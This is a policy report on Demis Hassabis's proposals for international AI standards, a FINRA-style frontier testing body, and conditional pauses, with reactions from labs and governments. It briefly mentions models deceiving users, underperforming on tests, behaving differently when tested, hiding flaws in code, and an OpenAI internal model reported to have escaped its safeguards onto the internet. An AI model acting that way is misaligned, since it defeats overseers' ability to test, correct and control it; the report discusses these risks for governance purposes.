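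Computing power is still the best candidate, because inspectors can use it to work out where to look. They would then have to test the models they found, and scientists don't agree on which tests would show that a model was safe.

The IAEA also carries out most of its compulsory inspections in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at some sites. An AI inspectorate would instead have to concentrate on the leaders, mainly the United States and China. The treaty promises countries without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, and an AI agreement could similarly offer smaller countries access to good models. The two leaders already have good models, so they would need a different reason to let inspectors in, most plausibly that each would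 learn whether the other was keeping its promises.

Nuclear inspections can fail even though inspectors can weigh the material. Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from the IAEA until 1991, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and went on to build a bomb. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't force a country to stop.

### What "minimum standards" would require

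In Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that the need for norms and rules would grow as AGI came closer. He said governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to help, but he had no specific recipe for getting them to cooperate. He made his broadest request that spring in his interview with Perrigo, asking for international standards on how developers build AI systems ("what designs and goals we give them") and how people deploy and use them.

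At Davos in January 2026, he made a more modest request. On stage with Amodei, he asked for "minimum safety standards for deployment", which would apply when a company puts a system into use, arguing that the technology would cross borders and affect everyone. In the Bloomberg interview, he discussed the final steps towards AGI, when developers are still building the system. He said it was no use for one company, one nation or even the West to hold back "unless the whole world agrees, at least on some kind of minimum standards".

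The difference matters because some dangers arise before a public release. A standard for deployment could stop a company from selling a chatbot that helps people make biological weapons. It might not stop a company from using an unreleased model to design its successor, unless the standard counted internal use as deployment. Hassabis's two main worries are misuse and loss of control, and a system could escape control before the company released it.

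He repeated the same two worries at the next international summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, where he told the BBC that the industry wanted "smart regulation" of the real risks. He had called for "smart, adaptable regulation" in London the previous June, as AFP reported in Geo News' *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025). He said rules had to follow the technology and the problems it turned out to cause. This is sensible, but it also let him put off saying what the rules should be.

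A usable standard would have to be much more definite. It might, for example, cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Before anyone used such a model, outside experts would have to spend a month trying to make it help with a biological attack, and the developer would have to fix whatever they found. Someone would have to choose the threshold and the experts, decide how much help was too much, and punish developers who broke the rules. Hassabis settled none of this in these interviews. He went further in July 2026, when he proposed a Standards Body in the United States that would test frontier models.

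His condition that the whole world must agree is also stricter than necessary. Only a few countries have companies that can train a frontier model, and standards enforced by both the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. A wider agreement would still be useful, because other countries could catch up or use stolen models. But waiting for every government to agree before starting would let any one of them block the standards.

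### Would governments agree?

At the Paris summit, fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, called for better coordination on AI governance, but the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Critics had already complained that it contained no enforceable commitments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector", while the British government said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not do enough on national security. Governments that could not agree on a non-binding text were a long way from letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

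Hassabis told Axios that there seemed to be less cooperation in the world, and in June he called international agreement "quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". In April 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that reaching AGI safely would be "very hard" in the present climate.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. This is much less than a set of standards, since neither government gave up anything or agreed to let the other check its work. It could still help in an emergency. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, the two governments would have a way to discuss it before China decided the attack was deliberate. The channel might also make it easier to negotiate inspections later.

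By then Hassabis had turned to a plan that could start without everyone's consent. He and Amodei had called for a US-led coalition at a meeting of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that in July he proposed the Standards Body, which the industry would fund and which would answer to the US government. He called it a starting point for "shared international standards". ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why China would heed an American body when China wants a global organisation that any country can join.

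That is a serious problem for the race between countries, but less so for the race between companies, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta are all subject to American law. A US body could start with them while diplomats negotiated with other countries. If its tests were good, other governments might copy them without accepting American authority. China would probably want to help write the tests before letting anyone use them on its companies.

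After he stopped running DeepMind day to day, Hassabis discussed independent oversight of the most powerful models with the leaders of other laboratories, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October 2026, three years after the Guardian interview, he again called for some kind of international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, as ABC Color's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reported. The only body he had described in detail by then was American. He also said that regulating AI had to be balanced against seizing its opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

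## How would his proposed US standards body for frontier AI work?

Hassabis proposed a US Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026, three weeks before he gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. The body would test the most capable AI models before their developers released them. The AI industry would pay most of the cost, and the US government would oversee the work. Hassabis had spent months discussing the idea with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and he told Axios that he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year.

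### The freeze of June 2026

A month before the essay, the US government used export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. The hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model had already alarmed officials and business leaders.

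Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release, with no established rules for either side to follow. OpenAI wanted to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted at first. It released the model to the public in July, after more negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies thought the government had overreacted to the problems its officials had found.

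Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted a procedure that everyone knew in advance. Officials could then act on test results, and companies could plan around a month of testing more easily than around an order that arrives overnight. The benefit to companies probably explains some of the praise his rivals gave the plan, so the praise is only weak evidence that they would accept strict tests.

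### What FINRA does

Hassabis modeled his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, the companies that buy and sell investments for their customers. FINRA is a nonprofit that those firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*). It writes rules, inspects brokers and can fine or expel them. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business.

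This arrangement combines an industry's money and expertise with a government's legal power. Hassabis's proposed body would need the money because testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power, and because the people who can do it well could earn far more at a lab than in the civil service. He was less specific about the legal power. He wrote that the body would work with "appropriate federal agencies" and the US National Laboratories, government research centres, some of which design the country's nuclear weapons, but he did not say which agency would play the SEC's role.

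He told Axios that most of the board should be independent of the industry. The board would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, alongside representatives of companies, government and open-source developers.

### From benchmark to release

Suppose an American company finishes training a model called Heron in January and plans to release it on 31 March.

The Standards Body would first have to decide whether Heron was a frontier model. It would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and set a threshold score for each. A developer whose model reached the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis gave no figures, but Heron might qualify by solving 80% of a set of hard programming and biology problems, while a start-up's model that solved 60% would be exempt.

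A definition based on ability would cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, which a computing threshold might miss. But inspectors can count chips before training starts, while benchmarks can be run only once the model exists. A developer might also deliberately make its model score badly to avoid the process. Hassabis expected labs to want the frontier label because it would bring prestige. That is plausible while the tests are voluntary, but less so once failing them could keep a product off the market.

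The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their computers from intruders, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. At first, they would also voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Heron's developer could hand it over on 1 March to give the testers the full month, but because 30 days is a maximum, the developer would still be taking part if it waited until 28 March.

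The testers would then look for dangerous abilities. They might ask Heron to break into a copy of a company's network, or have biologists check whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus. Because Heron can act as an agent, they would also look for attempts to bypass its safety rules and signs of deception. Hassabis also wanted them to check that a model put digital watermarks on the images it made and reasoned in text that people could read.

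Deception may be rare, which makes it difficult to rule out. If Heron deceived its users in one task out of 10,000, the testers would have to run about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If they ran 1,000 and saw nothing, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3%. After release, if Heron handled a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 100 deceptions a day. The test results are also reliable only if Heron behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and it might not if it recognised a test.

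Suppose the testers find that Heron can break into systems that hospitals cannot easily repair. In the voluntary stage, they could warn the company and the government, but the company could still release Heron on 31 March. Hassabis wanted frontier models to have to pass the assessment before anyone could deploy them in the United States, once it had proved "effective and robust". Heron's developer would then have to fix the problem before releasing the model there. Blocking deployment is the sort of penalty that can get companies out of a prisoners' dilemma. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or what would count as a pass.

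The body would update its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and drop those that had become too easy. It would consult the labs when writing the first tests. Later it would develop its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers, even by accident. The early tests would therefore be the easiest to game, and companies would be taking them while the body was deciding whether the tests worked.

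After Heron's release, its developer would still have to work with the body on any critical weakness that came to light. Companies also keep changing their models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warned that a certificate issued at one point in time fails when the system changes before the next measurement. The body would soon have more work than it could do if every small update to Heron needed another month of tests, but if updates never needed more tests, a company could submit a weak version and strengthen it later.

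Hassabis would also give the body a much larger power, which is to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the danger became serious enough. He mentioned this in only part of a sentence and did not say who would order the slowdown, how long it would last or how anyone would check that the labs were obeying. FINRA's experience offers limited help here, because it polices how brokers behave and does not ask the whole industry to do less business.

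### Amodei's agency

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published detailed views on regulation within five weeks that summer, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). All three wanted rules soon, but Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about who should have the final say.

Amodei called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Government officials could block a model they judged unsafe. Under Hassabis's plan, an industry-funded body would judge the models, and in the voluntary stage nobody could use its findings to stop Heron. The two plans become more similar once passing the tests is compulsory, but Hassabis did not say whether a company that failed could appeal to the government.

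His plan could start sooner than a new agency with the power to ban products, which would almost certainly need a law from Congress. Labs could begin sharing models as soon as the standards body had staff and computers. The standards body could also pay its experts more than an agency could.

A government agency can also depend on the industry it regulates. The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work. Boeing's staff did a lot of that work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency without its own experts would depend on AI companies in the same way.

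The plans could also work together, with the Standards Body running the tests and a federal agency deciding whether a model may go on sale. This would resemble the division of work between FINRA and the SEC more closely than either plan does alone, and testing could begin while Congress was still debating the agency.

### Who should pay the testers?

A body funded by the industry may come to serve the industry's interests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compared the idea to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling investments paid the agencies that rated those investments. They also noted that FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry governors, but that public governors can develop conflicts of interest too.

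Hassabis's answer was that the board would have an independent majority. He could also point out that the rating agencies competed for customers and could lose one by being strict, while a single standards body that every frontier lab had to pay would not face that risk. During the voluntary stage, however, a lab that disliked its results could stop submitting models and perhaps stop paying, so the body would be most vulnerable to pressure in its first years.

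Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy suggested that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and "tested". This seems a good compromise. Most of the expense is in computing and skilled testers, so a government or a group of foundations could afford to pay for writing the standards.

### What happens before release?

The tests would have the same gap as any standard for deployment, because Heron would be inside the company through January and February before any outsider saw it. If Heron was inclined to deceive people and its developer used it to write a successor's code, it could hide flaws in that code. A spy could also steal the model. A company that never released Heron might never have to submit it for testing.

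Hassabis told Axios that much of the danger would come from the labs' own future models. His recommendations on security, staff and safety research cover what happens inside a company, but the labs would only be "encouraged" to follow them. A slowdown, if ordered, would affect development as well as sales.

FINRA itself had trouble with a limit of this kind. It and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without uncovering his huge fraud. FINRA's defence was that he had run the fraud through his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to inspect. (The SEC did have that authority, and missed the fraud too.)

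A rival proposal that circulated in November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would put independent examiners inside the labs, like those who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as they already do for nuclear sites and disease laboratories, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Counting a lab's own use of a model as deployment would close part of the gap more simply.

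### China and open models

Hassabis's tests would apply to any frontier model deployed in the United States, wherever it was made. A Chinese developer would have to pass them to serve American customers, but not if it sold only in China. American rules also can't stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

Open models are even harder to regulate. The body could perhaps stop American cloud companies from offering a model that failed its tests, but a criminal in another country could still run a copy. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber abilities and far graver biological and nuclear threats might exist in open-source models, beyond any government's control. If he is right, there is little time for his proposal to work.

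Some opponents also think that testing helps China. Three days after the essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. But a month of tests is a small delay, and the most capable models were still American. A long slowdown that China did not join would do more harm.

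Hassabis hoped other countries would build on the American tests. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubted that even allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would readily accept an American body funded by American companies. They also warned that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would be security secrets. Greater secrecy would make it harder for foreign governments to judge whether its tests were fair.

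### Would the rules protect the biggest labs?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Under the essay's proposal, start-ups and universities would not have to submit models below the threshold, and open-source developers would have seats on the board. But a small company would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. It would then face tests that its larger rivals had helped to write, and a delay of up to a month would hurt a company with one product more than it would hurt Google. The Standards Body could reduce these disadvantages by basing fees on revenue and moving quickly to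 tests that no lab had seen.

### Is it too little, too late?

Some of the people most worried about AI thought the plan was far too weak. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, called it "far too little too late" and doubted that the body could enforce a slowdown. He wanted a long-term international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that Hassabis had a plan for finding out whether models were dangerous but no plan for what to do if they were.

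Soares also thought Hassabis spent too little time on how much experts disagree. According to Soares, some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more. Even the lower figure is far above what an aviation regulator would tolerate.

Soares's complaint about what happens to dangerous models is a little unfair, because once the tests became compulsory, a model that failed them could not be sold in the United States. But it would still exist, and Hassabis did not say whether its developer would have to lock it away, retrain it or stop work on the next one. Voluntary tests up to a month before release are also too modest a response to the problem as he described it. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

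In his defence, the body could start quickly and become stricter later, whereas no treaty of the kind Scher wanted was close to agreement. Good tests would also give governments evidence they would need for stronger measures. The plan would probably do a fair amount to stop customers from misusing models, but it would do much less about systems that escape their developers' control.

### What became of the plan?

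Altman, Musk and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella praised the proposal in July. *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, also lists several well-known investors and Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of the payments company Block, among those who praised it.

The White House was already considering a similar body. Claims Journal reported on 20 July that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped draw up a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Trump's chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled which tests the regulator would use or who would pay for it. The SEC would have been an odd supervisor, since its expertise is in financial markets.

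Meanwhile, the government prepared a narrower scheme under a June executive order. Enterprise DNA (2026) described it as a voluntary framework for testing whether models could help hackers. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to trusted commercial partners. This resembled the first stage of Hassabis's plan but covered only cybersecurity.

The White House did not publish the framework. Smaller labs objected, and critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start, according to Nolan (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said such oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". She was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to create a civilian-led federal framework.

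The plan for a regulator then stalled. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it. 李 (2026) reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

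Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. By the end of the month they had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They planned to launch it without government oversight and hoped to do so by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

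The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, because a centre in the Commerce Department already did some of that work. 李 reported that the planners had discussed candidates for the senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, but had not yet approached all of them. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round of assessments.

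This arrangement keeps FINRA's self-regulation by industry but leaves out the SEC's oversight. The companies can write good tests and learn from each other's accidents, but a private association can't ban a rival's model from the American market. Hassabis had proposed starting with voluntary tests and then making them compulsory, and making them compulsory still depends on the government.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The companies promised safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord was "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally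 binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Meta and Nvidia could sign the accord two months after the essay without accepting the regulator that Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed.

Competition law was also an obstacle to Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill with a narrow exemption for labs that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). The exemption would help labs warn each other about an attack, but it would not obviously let them agree to delay a model. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large labs' request for an exemption a ruse.

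The lawyers had not settled by November whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors. The planned authority had no federal overseer. Having one would probably make such an agreement safer for the companies, because they could show that a regulator had approved it and was watching how they used it.

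## Would Google DeepMind slow down if its rivals did?

Google DeepMind has made no public promise to stop or slow its work if others do. The closest thing to one is a short answer Hassabis gave in an interview at Davos in January 2026. He and Legg have made some supportive remarks since.

A conditional pause is a promise to slow or stop development if the other leading developers do the same. How far others can rely on it depends on who makes it. An executive who says a pause would be good is giving a personal opinion, which doesn't bind the company or the executive's successor. A company commitment has to come from someone with authority over the work, such as Pichai at Google, and has to state what the company will do and when. The company can still reverse that commitment unless it has signed a binding agreement that a court, a regulator or another government can enforce.

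### The letter Hassabis would not sign

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Hassabis refused. He told Mallaby that only the signatories would have stopped, that a pause needed the whole world, including China, and that nobody could have monitored it.

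He also thought a pause might do harm. In his example, the world bans AI development for ten years but keeps improving its chips. When the ban ends, a gifted programmer in a garage has as much computing power as a data centre. He preferred a race among a few leaders who all knew each other.

Suppose the computing power a company can afford doubles every year, and developers stop training for two years but keep buying chips. A training run that took 100 days before the pause would take 25 days after it, and a company with a quarter of the leader's chips could do what only the leader could do before. This is a serious objection to a ten-year pause but a much weaker one to the six-month pause in the letter, during which computing power would have grown by about 40%. The objection also leaves out what safety researchers would learn during the pause, and an agreement could limit chips as well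 as training.

### The hunger strike of September 2025

Hassabis had complained that only the signatories would stop, and Michaël Trazzi later asked him for a promise that avoided this problem. Trazzi, a 29-year-old former AI safety researcher from France, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters in September 2025. In a statement that Remmelt (2025) reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he said he was there to support Guido Reichstadter, who was fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco.

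Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did too, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind and Anthropic* reports that he asked DeepMind not to release new frontier models if its rivals agreed to a pause. That is a much weaker demand, because a company can keep building models without releasing them.

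He told Business Insider that if enough leaders made the promise in public, a coordinated pause would follow. That could work, depending on the wording. If Google promises to stop once OpenAI and Anthropic *have stopped*, and they promise the same about Google, everyone waits for someone else to stop first. If each promises to stop once the others *have agreed to stop*, the pause begins for all of them when the last company agrees.

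The major companies were unlikely to all agree to stop without pressure from the US government, so Trazzi might have done better to ask Hassabis to lobby for that pressure. But the promise Trazzi requested was easy to make. No other company had agreed to stop, so Hassabis would not have had to delay any models.

### What Hassabis said at Davos

Four months later, Emily Chang of Bloomberg put a similar idea to Hassabis. If all the other big AI companies were willing to pause the development of bigger models so that regulation could catch up and society could adjust, she asked, would he advocate for that? "I think so," he replied, according to the passage from Robert Wright's newsletter in *Hassabis on the future of AI*.

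He spent most of the rest of his answer on his old hope for a CERN-like project and his condition that the whole world agree on at least some minimum standards. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

He agreed only to *advocate* for a pause, which was what Chang had asked. He did not say that Google DeepMind would stop. His view may not have changed much since 2023, when he objected that other companies would carry on. Chang's question removed that problem by assuming they were all willing to pause, and he still wanted the whole world to take part. His tone had changed, since in 2023 he had warned that a pause could make things worse.

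Wright noted that advocates of AI safety applauded the answer online, but he thought it was easy to give because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That is fair, but the answer can still be useful, because protesters, employees and journalists can now hold Hassabis to it, and a rival considering a pause has some reason to call him.

In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Shakeel Hashim described executives at a meeting who wanted someone to get them out of a race. At the same meeting, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, declared a "rupture" in the international order. When Amodei said there that he would like more time, the moderator replied that he could just slow down, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. Amodei responded by citing competition from abroad.

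### *Pacing the Frontier*

By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

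The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such a tool might let inspectors confirm that a data centre had stopped a training run without seeing the company's code. The signatories did not say when anyone should use these tools, so someone who opposed a pause in 2026 but thought the option might be useful later could sign in good conscience.

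Legg signed, as did Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Laura Weidinger and Stephanie Chan, staff research scientists at Google, also signed. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer there, added a comment asking for "much, much better coordination". The first 20 signatories shown on the website include Amodei and Ilya Sutskever but not Hassabis. In her own comment, Chan listed Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

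The signatories who commented did so in a personal capacity, and the statement commits no company to anything. But the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division signed it too, so research leaders at several competitors now know that the others are worried, and that the others know this about them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because of this shared awareness. He wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was more guarded and warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

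### Google's reaction when rivals held back

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials. The same month, Brin told several hundred employees that DeepMind had to work faster, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026). Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back by August. He compared the mood to a yellow flag in a motor race, when nobody may overtake, but noted that there was no formal agreement.

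Google was also holding back its new flagship model, but it did so because internal tests showed the model trailing competitors. In August it reorganised its AI leadership to speed up. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) put Google's planned spending for the year at as much as $205 billion.

This is some evidence that Google treats a rival's hesitation as a chance to catch up. It isn't conclusive, because Google was behind, and a company that is behind can work faster for months without making the world's most advanced AI any more dangerous. Google's rivals also hadn't asked it to join a pause.

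On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Musk and Altman agreed with him within hours. That evening, Hassabis posted that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Berkowitz counted this as all four of the biggest labs endorsing a slower pace, which overstates the evidence about Google. Hassabis had given up running the lab five weeks earlier, and Berkowitz quoted nobody who could change Gemini's schedule.

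Legg gave the fullest response from inside Google DeepMind. He told the *Financial Times* that AI's abilities were advancing "very, very fast" and that the industry must not let them get ahead of safety, as 凤凰网 reported on 17 September. He thought Amodei's idea of slowing frontier releases without completely halting research was worth considering, but said people still had to discuss how to do it. He didn't give a date or threshold, or promise anything on Google's behalf. In their essay for the DeepMind Institute that week, Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah criticised how quickly OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, but they thought the industry could keep building more capable models if it designed them to keep their reasoning visible.

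### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, to work on safety and security. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve its successors. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

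By 5 December, none of Hassabis, Legg, Kavukcuoglu or Pichai appeared to have responded in public. Five days is a short time for a large company to answer proposals that affect its main research programme, so their silence doesn't amount to a refusal. Kavukcuoglu, who runs Gemini, made his most recent statement before the two essays came out, in a *Financial Times* interview of 29 November. He said he wanted to speed up the work on AGI.

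### What would stop?

Before Google could promise to match its rivals, it would have to know what they were doing. People have used "pause" and "slowdown" for quite different things:

| What would stop or slow | Who raised it | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Development of bigger models | Chang, in her question to Hassabis | Selling existing models, improving them and buying chips |
| Releases of frontier models | Amodei, in the version Legg discussed | Training new models and using them inside the company |
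| Using a new model to improve its successors, for 14 days | Anthropic, for its own models | Capabilities research with older models |
| Work on AI above an agreed level of ability | Altman and Brockman | Everything below that level |

Slower releases would do the least about the danger that worried the July signatories, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. Governments and the public would also know less than before about how far AI had come. The 14-day wait targets this problem, but two weeks is very short. Developers could get around a ban on bigger models by using better training to make a model more capable without making it larger.

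Google also has an interest in which kind of slowdown others choose. If everyone stopped training on the same day, a company that was behind would stay behind. A limit on AI capability would restrict the leaders first and let the others catch up, so Google should prefer the limit if it is behind. If Kavukcuoglu is right that Google is back in the leading group, it has less reason to prefer the limit.

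### Who counts, and who checks?

Hassabis's condition of worldwide agreement is very hard to meet. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all ten agreed would be about 35%. In practice they would influence one another, and a government could force the reluctant ones. But under his condition, even a company too far behind to matter could block a pause. Google could instead name the four or five developers whose restraint it would match, and say how it would respond if another developer crossed an agreed line.

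Somebody would have to check whether the rivals had slowed down. In his second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he wants the law to require outside evaluators inside each laboratory, with access like an employee's. They could see whether researchers were using a new model during a waiting period, which nobody could learn by counting chips from outside. This would work for American companies if Congress passed such a law. Without a treaty, it is hard to imagine American evaluators working inside Chinese laboratories, or Chinese evaluators inside American ones.

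### "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

In September, President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). He and his allies argue that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. They think that if the leading country gains a lasting military and economic advantage, slowing down would not be worth it, even if it were safer.

Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and halve their pace while China continues at full speed. China would catch up after a year, in which the Americans would have made six months' worth of progress, so they would have gained six extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, China would catch up after six months, and the gain would be the same. A six-week delay by every American laboratory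 would use up about a quarter of that six-month lead.

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States' lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Both support bills to restrict China's access to chips, which would lengthen the lead and give more time for precautions. But if Chinese laboratories are closer than the Americans believe, or can copy American methods quickly, there may be very little time for them.

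Trump's argument is strongest against a pause that only Americans observe, which Hassabis has never asked for. If China also paused, with inspections, the order of the race would stay roughly the same. But that would require an agreement between the two governments, and a president who believes that the winner takes everything will be reluctant to negotiate one. *Open Magazine* reported that China was promoting cooperation and objected to treating AI governance as a contest that China must not win.

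David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise he would regard their appeals as an attempt to get rules that favoured them. Their delays partly met his challenge, and both companies acknowledged that the delays had drawbacks.

Google could meet it without giving up its place in the race. Pichai could announce, for example, that Google would observe the same 14-day wait as Anthropic as long as OpenAI did too, and would let outside evaluators confirm it. The commitment would be small and Google could withdraw it at any time, but unlike Hassabis's answer at Davos, it would bind the people who run Gemini.

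## Has the company acted on the warnings?

Google DeepMind has a written safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, that applies to the people who run Gemini. The company published the first version on 17 May 2024, just before governments and AI companies met at a safety summit in Seoul, and has revised it three times since. Google can change the policy whenever it likes, but the framework is still the best source on what the company intends to do if one of its models becomes dangerous, and on how much that depends on its rivals.

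### How the framework works

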